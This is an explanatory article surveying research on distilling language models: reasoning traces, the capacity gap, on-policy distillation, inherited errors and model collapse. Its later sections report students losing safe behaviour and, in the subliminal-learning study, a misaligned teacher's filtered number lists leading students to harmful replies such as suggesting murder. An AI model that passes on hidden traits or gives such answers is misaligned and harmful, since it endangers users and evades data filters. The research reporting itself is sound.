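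The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on the two maths tests. GPT-4o is far larger but doesn't write long reasoning traces, though OpenAI's o1, a closed model that does, scored 79.2% on AIME 2024. On GPQA the student scored 33.8%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o and 25% for guessing. The student had learned to work through competition problems, but with so few parameters it probably had little scientific knowledge to draw on.

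### A thousand traces or a million

Training on traces can work with very little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each of 59,029 questions. They removed most questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors.

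The student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 (from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems), from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. A student trained on all 59,000 examples solved only one more AIME problem, while one trained on a random 1,000 scored just 36.7%, so the choice of examples mattered more than the number.

Muennighoff and colleagues then tried a method that needs no further training. When the student was about to stop reasoning, their software added the word "Wait" and let it continue. In one example, the student had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it went through the letters again and found three. Adding "Wait" raised the AIME score to 56.7%. Since the word contains no information about the problem, the student must already have been able to correct some of its mistakes.

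The team thinks that the ability to reason comes from pretraining and that their 1,000 examples "just activate" it. That is plausible, because so few examples can't contain much maths, and only 53.6% of the traces reached a correct answer. But DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 72.6% after training on 800 times as many examples. It also had a different teacher, so the extra examples may not be the only reason for its score, but training on 1,000 examples evidently left room for improvement.

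A smaller student kept improving with more data. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions, answers and teachers. The final dataset has 1.2 million examples (850,000 maths, 250,000 code and 100,000 science), with traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Four successive datasets had about 17,000, 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million examples. Qwen models with 7 billion parameters trained on them scored 14.3%, 29.3%, 60.7% and 69.0% respectively on AIME 2024. The recipe changed each time too, but scores also rose with dataset size in controlled runs from 316 to 31,600 examples.

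Surprisingly, they found that having the teacher answer the same question up to 16 times was about as useful as adding new questions, and that removing doubtful answers didn't help. On maths data, training on answers that a GPT model had verified gave an average score of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for an equally large random set. This result and the many wrong traces in s1 suggest that a student learns a good deal from the steps of a solution, even when the final answer is wrong.

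Guha and colleagues held back four benchmarks until the end to check that they hadn't just fitted their recipe to the tests. Their student beat DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student on three of them, including AIME 2025 (53.3% to 38.0%) and a university-run maths competition (42.7% to 25.0%). It scored slightly lower (10.2% to 12.4%) on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test in many specialist subjects.

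The paper also reports a 20.5-point lead on GPQA Diamond, based on Guha and colleagues' measurement of 33.2% for DeepSeek's student. DeepSeek reports 49.1% for the same model, which would reduce the lead to less than five points.

### New ability, or better use of old ability?

A higher score can mean that a student solves problems it never could before, or that it more often gets right what it used to get right occasionally. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, separate the two by letting a model try each problem many times. If a model solves problem *i* with probability *p*_i on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

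$$p_{i,k} = 1 - (1 - p_i)^k$$

They call the average of *p*_i over all problems accuracy, and the average of *p*_{i,k} capability. In their example, one model solves two problems 90% of the time and a third 0.3% of the time, while another solves each of the three 50% of the time. The first model has the higher accuracy, 60% to 50%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the second model is almost certain to solve all three, while the first has only about a 54% chance of solving the third.

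Kim and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with two students based on it. DeepSeek had trained one on R1's outputs. Kim and colleagues trained the other on traces from QwQ-32B, using only problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. This second student raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew. It also never solved seven of the 18 hard problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts.

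With 256 attempts per problem, DeepSeek's student did solve more of AIME 2025 than its base model, 21 problems (70.0%) compared with 17 (56.7%), and the base model solved no more with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation increases capability only when it introduces new knowledge. Their experiment can't establish that, because DeepSeek's student also had a different teacher and up to 800,000 examples, while the student they trained had fewer than 30,000 and none on problems beyond the base model's reach. More practice on harder problems could explain the result without any new knowledge.

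Another of their experiments shows that some correct answers are more useful for training than others. Training the base model on its own correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.8 points, while training it on correct answers from a version of the same model that had gone through reinforcement learning raised it by 11.6 points. The more useful answers weren't noticeably longer, and they contained fewer phrases such as "let's verify". Length and signs of reflection are therefore poor guides to which answers are worth imitating, at least in models this small.

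The cleanest separation of facts from skills uses artificial tasks. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, represent facts as 25 random tables, each of which gives a digit for every pair of digits. Because the tables follow no rule, a model has to memorise them. The skill is combining lookups in the right order. If ∘₁ means "look up in table 1", a chain and a tree with three steps look like this:

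$$\text{chain: } ((a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c) \circ_3 d \qquad \text{tree: } (a \circ_1 b) \circ_3 (c \circ_2 d)$$

The student initially knew 20 tables. It could do chains, where each step uses the result just before it, but almost no trees, where the model has to set one result aside while it works out another. One teacher also knew the other five tables, and another could also do trees. The student trained on-policy, on answers it generated itself, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each token.

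Averaged over four base models, students trained on answers from the teacher with the extra skill solved 79.1% of trees whose shapes had not appeared in any training. Students taught by an unimproved copy of themselves solved 0.7%. Students of the teacher with the extra tables answered only 13.1% of single lookups in those tables correctly.

This failure comes mostly from the loss. The usual on-policy loss is the reverse KL divergence, while conventional distillation uses forward KL:

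$$\text{reverse: } \sum_v p(v) \log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad \text{forward: } \sum_v q(v) \log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Here *q* is the teacher's probability for token *v* and *p* is the student's. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so, as Tang and Yang explain, a right answer that the student almost never gives counts for very little. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so missing that answer adds a large penalty. Switching to forward KL raised the share of correct lookups from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another. The results were about the same when the training text came from the teacher.

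That last setting is closest to ordinary imitation, which also minimises the forward divergence on average. The paper's title therefore applies to the usual form of on-policy distillation, not to distillation in general. Imitation can teach facts, but only those in the examples, because a student cannot work out the entries of a random table from anything else in the data. However, a student that has practised a skill on some problems can use it on others.

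Tang and Yang found the same pattern with real questions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen student fell from 11.3% to 9.6% on 809 questions about events of 2026 after on-policy training with reverse KL, even though it trained on those same questions and its teacher scored 84.6%. On 201 new competition maths problems, a student of a different teacher improved from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of 13 problems. That teacher scored 43.8%.

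### Beyond the subjects in the training data

If students learn skills more than facts, training in one subject should help in others. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on maths alone and tested them on programming, science and following instructions. Their main dataset has 20,480 problems, with traces and correct answers from Qwen3-32B. For comparison, they used the same examples without the traces, leaving a short worked summary and the answer. They also tried traces from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and solutions from the NuminaMath collection, which the paper treats as low quality. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

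| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | GPQA Diamond | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Maths with traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Maths without traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Countdown with traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |

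Removing the traces eliminated nearly all of the gain in competition maths, even though the problems, teacher and final answers stayed the same. Traces from a number game improved programming and science more than short solutions to real maths problems did. The game contains no scientific facts, so the student must have learned something about how to work, such as checking a step and going back when it fails. Maths traces also raised the MMLU-Pro score by 12.6 points without teaching new facts about law or history, so the model presumably knew more than it had been able to use.

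The base model made a large difference. Trained on the same maths traces, InternLM2.5-20B, an older model with more parameters, improved only from 1.7% to 16.7% on AIME and got worse at following instructions. Ren and colleagues also tried smaller models, and the weaker ones improved little or got worse, even in maths, while their answers became longer. The paper suggests that these models copy the wordiness of the traces but not the method. Something similar happened with LLaMA and ChatGPT in 2023.

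Training time also matters. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at maths but had gained little elsewhere, and some scores had fallen. The wider gains appeared only over eight passes. Gudibande and colleagues trained for only one pass, so they may have stopped training their student models too early. But this can't explain much of their result, because short conversational answers are easier to learn than long traces.

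*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found similar transfer with on-policy distillation. Practising on code or science questions generally improved students' maths, and the choice of teacher made more difference than the subject. But transfer was poor in one OpenThoughts experiment, where a student trained only on maths averaged 10.9 on programming tests, compared with 29.5 for one trained only on code.

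### When the traces are missing

Companies that sell access to closed models often hide the models' reasoning, so a customer may have only the final answers or actions to train on. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured the effect of removing the reasoning from training data for agents that carry out tasks on websites. A student trained on its teacher's actions and reasoning completed 41.5% of tasks, and one trained on the actions alone completed 33.6%. Students trained with each piece of reasoning cut to 500 or 250 characters did even worse, completing 31.0% and 26.8%, perhaps because they learned to stop partway through their reasoning.

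A more recent experiment failed badly. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trained a student on 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs by leading models in a store-running simulation, without their hidden reasoning. The student became much better at predicting what the leading models would do, with its loss on unseen actions falling from 0.499 to 0.273. But when it ran the store itself from 24 starting points, 17 runs ended early because of errors such as malformed commands, and no run beat the reference profit.

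The paper tentatively suggests that the student copied the leading models' habit of issuing many small commands but not the reasoning that had kept track of them. Runs could last around 1,000 commands, and an error rate of one in a thousand is enough to end most runs of that length. The seven runs that finished earned on average $1,284 more than the untrained model, but the uncertainty was $1,763, so the true difference could be zero.

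Even when the training data includes the teacher's reasoning, a lower training loss can come with worse results. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, trained students on two teachers' verified reasoning traces for the same problems. Students trained on traces from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 had a much lower training loss than those trained on traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but did worse on reasoning benchmarks.

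### What remains of the 2023 conclusion

Gudibande and colleagues were right that style is easier to copy than ability and that untrained raters can't reliably tell them apart. They were also mostly right about facts, since broad imitation still teaches a model few facts beyond those in the examples. The trade-off between style and ability also remains. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a small Qwen model trained to show traits such as concern for animal welfare acquired them more strongly from GPT-4.1's rewritten answers than from its own, but GPT-4.1's answers also lowered its GPQA score more.

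Their claim that imitation doesn't improve coding or problem solving no longer holds. Their finding that more data doesn't help no longer holds either, at least for reasoning traces. But their advice to build better base models looks good in hindsight, because the students that later did well started from much stronger base models.

Longer traces have the most direct support as a reason for the change, because Ren and colleagues removed them and kept everything else the same. The evidence for stronger base models is also good, but InternLM and Qwen differ in many ways besides strength. Checkable answers seem to matter mainly earlier, when the teacher itself is being trained. Filtering out a teacher's wrong answers did little for students in OpenThoughts, but R1 could learn to reason by trial and error only because software could check its results. Checkable answers also give researchers a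 better test than asking crowd workers which response they prefer.

None of these studies trained LLaMA-13B, the strongest student of 2023, on modern traces. Doing so would cost little today, and it would show how much of the early failure was due to the base model and how much to ChatGPT's short answers.

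## Why can a stronger teacher produce a worse student?

A stronger teacher usually helps, but sometimes the student is too small to reproduce what the teacher does. The student may also learn to continue the teacher's text but not its own, which contains different mistakes. If the teacher has learned more facts than the student, its outputs will include some that are new to the student, and training on those can teach the student to guess.

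### The capacity gap

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula to 697 training runs, with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured each model by its average loss per token on real text, where lower is better. The students trained from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities. The formula is

$$L_S = L_T + R \cdot G$$

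with

$$R = \bigl(A\,N_S^{-\alpha} + B\,D_S^{-\beta}\bigr)^{\gamma}, \qquad G = L_T^{-c_0}\,\Bigl[1 + \Bigl(\frac{L_T}{d_1 \tilde{L}_S}\Bigr)^{1/f_1}\Bigr]^{-c_1 f_1}$$

Here *L*_S is the student's loss, *L*_T is the teacher's, and *L̃*_S is the loss the same student would reach on real text without a teacher. *N*_S is the student's parameter count, and *D*_S is the number of tokens it trains on. The other symbols are fitted constants.

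In words, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect copying. The factor *R* makes the penalty smaller for a larger student or more data, and *G* makes it larger as the teacher improves. With the paper's constants, a student of 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens comes out as follows:

| Teacher's loss | Copying penalty | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.01 | 2.61 |
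| 2.4 | 0.08 | 2.48 |
| 2.2 | 0.25 | 2.45 |
| 2.0 | 0.47 | 2.47 |
| 1.9 | 0.58 | 2.48 |

Without any teacher, this student would reach 2.48. Improving the teacher from 2.2 to 1.9 therefore cancels the whole benefit of distillation. The differences are only about 1%, roughly the formula's margin of error, so the exact best teacher is uncertain. But the experiments also directly showed the reversal, known as the capacity gap.

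According to Busbridge and colleagues, a teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) looked for a fixed relation between the student's size and the best teacher's size, which Busbridge and colleagues regard as a special case. They explain why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student with a simplified mathematical model in which the teacher has a limited budget for fitting a function. A more capable teacher uses part of that budget on components the student can't represent, so it provides a weaker version of the components the student could have learned.

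Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, looked for the same effect on ordinary benchmarks. They paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with each of 24 teachers and trained it on a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the real next tokens. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student raised the student's average accuracy by 4.3%, and the 8-billion-parameter one raised it by 2.8%. These gains are relative to a score of about 40% without a teacher, so the two results differ by only about half a percentage point. The scores are also noisy, and each is the best of several mixtures. Still, the 8-billion-parameter teacher produced a 4.3% gain after just 30 billion tokens of training, so training it on ten times as many tokens evidently did not help the student.

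### Small students and long traces

These two studies used the teacher's probabilities, and Busbridge and colleagues say they can't be sure that their results carry over to training on text alone. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested that case. They trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 maths problems and averaged the scores over five maths benchmarks. The long traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview and the short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In a separate comparison, the large teacher had 72 billion parameters and the small one 3 billion. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 students:

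| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The evidence on trace length is stronger than the evidence on teacher size. All three students of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, but only the smallest did clearly better with the small teacher. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on a mixture of one long trace for every four short ones, higher than with either kind alone. The student's specialisation matters as well as its size, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths lost much less from long traces than the general model of the same size.

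A student can get worse if it is trained on too few of the teacher's outputs. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 correct traces from DeepSeek-R1. With 8,000, all nine got worse at maths. Gemma-3-1B fell to about a quarter of its original score, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting score after 16,000 traces, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model was slightly above its own after 32,000. The two smallest models never recovered. Even with all 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

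Li, Yue and colleagues used 7,500 examples, which is close to the low point of this curve, so their results probably make long traces look worse for small students than they would look with more data. After training on 8,000 traces, the Qwen models showed signs of reflection, such as "wait", in about 75% of their answers, up from under 5%, but they could not yet recheck their work well.

### How errors build up

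To see why longer answers hurt, Luo and colleagues used random arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations, which require only calculation. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy dropped by 30%. The model restated equations and proposed alternatives, but repeated similar mistakes.

Suppose a student goes wrong at 1% of its steps and never recovers. Its chance of still being correct after *n* steps is 0.99^*n*, which is 82% after 20 steps, 37% after 100 and 13% after 200. If it instead has a 20% chance of correcting itself at each step after going wrong, it will be correct about 95% of the time, however long the answer is.

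Training on a teacher's text gives a student little practice at this kind of recovery, because every token it learns to predict follows text the teacher wrote, and a strong teacher seldom makes the student's mistakes. When the student is used, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this a train-test mismatch, or exposure bias. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which researchers attribute poor text to this mismatch, and one in which they doubt how much it matters.

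### Which mistakes the loss penalises

The choice of loss matters too when a student can't match its teacher exactly, because forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability and reverse KL by the student's. Suppose there are two good next steps and one mistake, and a small student can manage only one of these two compromises:

| | First good step | Second good step | Mistake | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
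|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours student A, which covers both good steps but makes the mistake 30% of the time. Reverse KL favours student B, which almost never takes one of the good steps but rarely makes the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues found that reverse KL reduces the variety of a student's answers and that the better choice depends on the task. Reverse KL was much better for instruction tuning, while forward KL also did well on school maths.

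### On-policy distillation step by step

On-policy distillation addresses the mismatch by letting the student write the training text. Agarwal and colleagues combine it with ordinary distillation in one loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{fixed data}}[D(y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{student}}[D(y)]$$

*D*(*y*) is the average divergence between teacher and student over the tokens of answer *y*, and λ is the share of answers that the student writes. Training is fully on-policy when λ is 1. With Google's T5 models, the gains over the starting student were on average 1.9 times those of earlier distillation methods in arithmetic and 2.1 times in summarisation.

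Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a simple version, which this AI company runs as follows:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.
3. Each token gets a penalty, log *p* − log *q*, where *p* is the student's probability and *q* the teacher's.
4. Training makes tokens with high penalties less likely, and the student answers new prompts.

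If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 4.1 when the teacher would have given it 0.01, and 0.2 when the teacher would have given it 0.5. In the company's example, a question asks how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as plain arithmetic. The penalties fall on the words that begin the wrong line of thought. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows from the words before it.

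Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two phases for its smaller models: training on the teachers' text, then on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab quotes these results from it:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

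On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the time, assuming the teacher already exists. The teacher scores every token, while reinforcement learning gives one score per answer. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, on-policy distillation raised a Qwen3-8B base model from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 with about 77,000 prompts. The company estimates by extrapolation that reaching 70% by training only on the teacher's text would take 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times the computation. It had planned to use a 32-billion-parameter teacher but switched to the finished Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the student, because the smaller model performed slightly better.

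### When on-policy distillation fails

A higher-scoring teacher can also undo what a student has learned. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained JustRL-1.5B, a version of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that had gone through reinforcement learning. The teacher was DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which scored slightly higher. JustRL fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning. Using the version of JustRL from before reinforcement learning as the teacher had almost exactly the same effect.

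The likely reason is that DeepSeek's two students had learned from the same data and assigned similar probabilities to JustRL's text, so the smaller one had little new to learn from the larger one. The smaller student improved far more when it was distilled from a version of the larger one that had also been trained with reinforcement learning than when it was distilled from the version without that training.

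The teacher must also reason in a way similar enough to the student's. Li, Zuo and colleagues got better results for a 1.7-billion-parameter base model when the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter base model trained with reinforcement learning than when it was Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model of the same size. But in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm was the most capable of the teachers and the least effective at teaching. So you can't tell from a teacher's training method whether it will suit a given student. Training the student on some of the teacher's text first, as Alibaba did, fixed some of the failing pairs.

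Feedback also gets less reliable late in a long answer, where the teacher scores text unlike any it would write. So on-policy distillation moves part of the mismatch from the student to the teacher. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports that training often stalls while the two models' predictions still differ substantially. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) finds that students often miss good options where the predictions differ most, and adds forward KL at those points.

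All of this requires the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, which customers of a closed model often can't get. Even if they can get the teacher's few most likely tokens, the list may not include the one the student chose. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that it also causes problems when the teacher and student use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A customer could still ask a closed model to grade or correct the student's answers in words, but that gives much less information per answer.

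### Facts the student doesn't know

Suppose a student is trained on a thousand questions about obscure people, each answered with a confident date of birth. The student can memorise the individual dates, but it can also learn from the examples as a whole to state a date whether or not it knows one.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying the share of training questions whose answers were new to the model. The model learned new facts much more slowly than facts that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned the new ones, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion. This may partly explain why broad imitation of ChatGPT made LLaMA worse at factual questions in 2023.

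*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises other studies of how the guessing spreads. One found that a model answers unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar questions were answered in its training data. If so, training it on examples where the answer is "I don't know" should teach it to admit ignorance. Another found that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. None of these experiments compared weak and strong teachers, so the link to teacher strength is an inference. A teacher that knows more will probably include more in its answers that the student doesn't know.

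### Choosing a teacher, a trace length and a data size

A teacher's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it will teach. It is safer to train the intended student separately on samples from each of several teachers, including one near its own size, and compare the results. But a small trial can be misleading, as Luo and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter student would have failed a trial with 8,000 long traces and passed one with 32,000.

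With only a few thousand examples, a student of up to 3 billion parameters learns better from mostly short traces. Long traces work better for larger students or with much more data. These thresholds come from maths tests on models from 2024 and 2025, and students that start with more knowledge of the subject can probably learn from long traces at smaller sizes. A developer who can run the teacher should consider training the student first on the teacher's text and then on-policy.

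For factual questions, the developer can check which ones the student already answers correctly at least some of the time, and train on those. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites research in which training on facts a model probably knew gave better test accuracy than training on everything. The same filter would be a mistake for reasoning problems, since Muennighoff and colleagues got good results for s1 by removing problems the model could already solve.

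## Which errors, habits and hidden traits does a student inherit?

A student inherits its teacher's consistent mistakes and much of its manner, and may give the teacher's name as its own. It can also pick up a preference from data that never mentions that preference, though this has happened mainly when teacher and student share a base model, and some models seem unaffected. Safe behaviour carries over less reliably. Students often answer harmful requests that their teachers refuse, including some that the students refused before training.

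### Errors and bias

The lasting damage from wrong answers depends on how consistent the mistakes are, whether they come from a teacher model or from invalid examples like some of Dynosaur's.

If a teacher's mistakes are random, a student can average them out. Guha and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1, using the task of classifying US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. R1 was right 73.9% of the time. They had it label 2,000 opinions five times each, kept the answers that agreed with the majority, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on those. The student scored 81.9% without any expert labels, and 82.8% when they used expert labels to pick the answers instead.

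The same filter makes consistent mistakes more common. Suppose a teacher gives the wrong date for a battle 70% of the time, always the same one, and the right date 30% of the time. If a developer asks five times and keeps the most common answer, the wrong date will end up in the training data about 84% of the time.

Bias is a consistent error of this kind. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which students showed more gender bias than their teachers. Its explanation is that a student can overfit to the most common patterns in the teacher's output.

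### Students that give another company's name

*Just Ask* (2026) tested 41 models, and 11 named the wrong developer at least some of the time. Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, with some models claiming more than one. *Just Ask* takes this as a sign that text from these companies dominates the data other developers use for further training.

Distillation is a reasonable guess, but a wrong name doesn't prove it. People post chatbot conversations online, so training data collected from the web will include some in which ChatGPT gives its name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists cases that are hard to explain by distillation from a rival. OpenAI's GPT-4 called itself GPT-3, and Google's Gemini-Pro called itself Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. Models may also make up some names, as Baidu's ERNIE may have done when it answered "OpenCore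 AI" in the *Just Ask* tests.

A correct name is even weaker evidence of where a model's training data came from, because the developer can delete the teacher's name from the data with a text search or add examples in which the student gives the right one. When a model gives a rival's name, that is a reason to investigate its data, but it can't establish how much of the rival's text the developer used, whether the developer collected it on purpose, or whether it improved the model.

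### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on the output of earlier models over several generations. According to the summary in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025), such models gradually lose the ability to model human text. Researchers use the term "model collapse" inconsistently, and this loss is one of its meanings.

Sampling alone is enough to produce the effect. Suppose 1% of human sentences contain a certain rare word, and a crude model uses the word as often as it appears in a sample of 100 of those sentences. The chance that the sample doesn't contain the word is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the word is missing, the model never writes it, and no later model trained only on its output can recover it. If the word survives, the next model, trained on 100 of this model's sentences, could lose it in a similar way. By the tenth model,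 the word has disappeared in about 84% of cases. Common words are much less likely to disappear, so the text becomes more uniform.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it. The same example illustrates why. Let *p* be the word's true share and *N* the number of sentences each model writes. After *n* generations, the variance of the recorded share around *p* is

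$$\text{replacing the data: } p(1-p)\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^n\right] \qquad \text{keeping everything: at most } \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k^2}$$

When everything stays in the pool, the *k*th batch makes up only 1/*k* of it, so each new sampling error adds less variance than the one before. The total variance never exceeds 1.65 times the first model's. With *N* = 100, ten generations multiply the first model's variance by almost 10 if each batch replaces the last, and by at most about 1.5 if the developer keeps everything. But keeping the data can't restore a word that the original sample missed.

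A distilled student is usually one generation away from its teacher, and its base model has already trained on a great deal of human text. The narrowing in a single step therefore matters more here than the effects of ten generations of pure copying.

### One teacher or several

Schaffelder and Gatt had language models answer the questions in Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions with answers written by people. The models' answers were on average three times as long as the human ones and less varied in wording, though nearly as varied in meaning. They then trained Llama 3.1 students on answers from one model, from four models or from people.

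The table gives the original Llama's perplexity on the students' writing, as a measure of how far that writing had narrowed. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a low value means predictable text. For the 8-billion-parameter student trained on answers from small models, the table also gives self-preference bias, which measures how strongly the model favours its own summaries of news articles over those by others.

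| Training data | Perplexity of the student's text | Self-preference bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0.258 |
| One model's answers | 1.26 | 0.193 |
| Four models' answers | 1.38 | 0.159 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | −0.013 |

Using four teachers helped on both measures, but on perplexity it closed less than a tenth of the gap between one teacher and human data. The single teacher was also the same Llama model as the student, so the gain may come from using other models rather than from using several. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from the effects of other differences between their datasets.

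If many developers use the same few teachers, their students could also come to resemble one another. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found an example in DeepSeek's distilled models. For some prompts, whether the Llama-based student refuses depends on the first sentence of its reasoning, and a Qwen-based student of the same teacher shows this pattern too. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the outcome is determined more gradually as the model reasons. This is evidence that two students share a quirk, but it falls far short of showing that models in general are becoming more alike.

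### Traits that aren't visible in the data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026. Their best-known experiment went like this:

1. They instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls, which made it the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
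3. A filter removed any answers that referred to the trait.
4. They trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. They asked this student to name its favourite animal.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained on a teacher's number lists named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students whose teacher had no favourite. Training on number lists alone therefore can't explain the difference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

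In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned and tended to give malicious answers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but students still became more likely to give harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026) takes its headline from one student's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband.

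Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that she suspected the filter had missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers can't tell which ones go with a trait. A later replication supports him. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would rank them correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a person reading the lists has little chance of telling them apart.

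### Why a shared starting point matters

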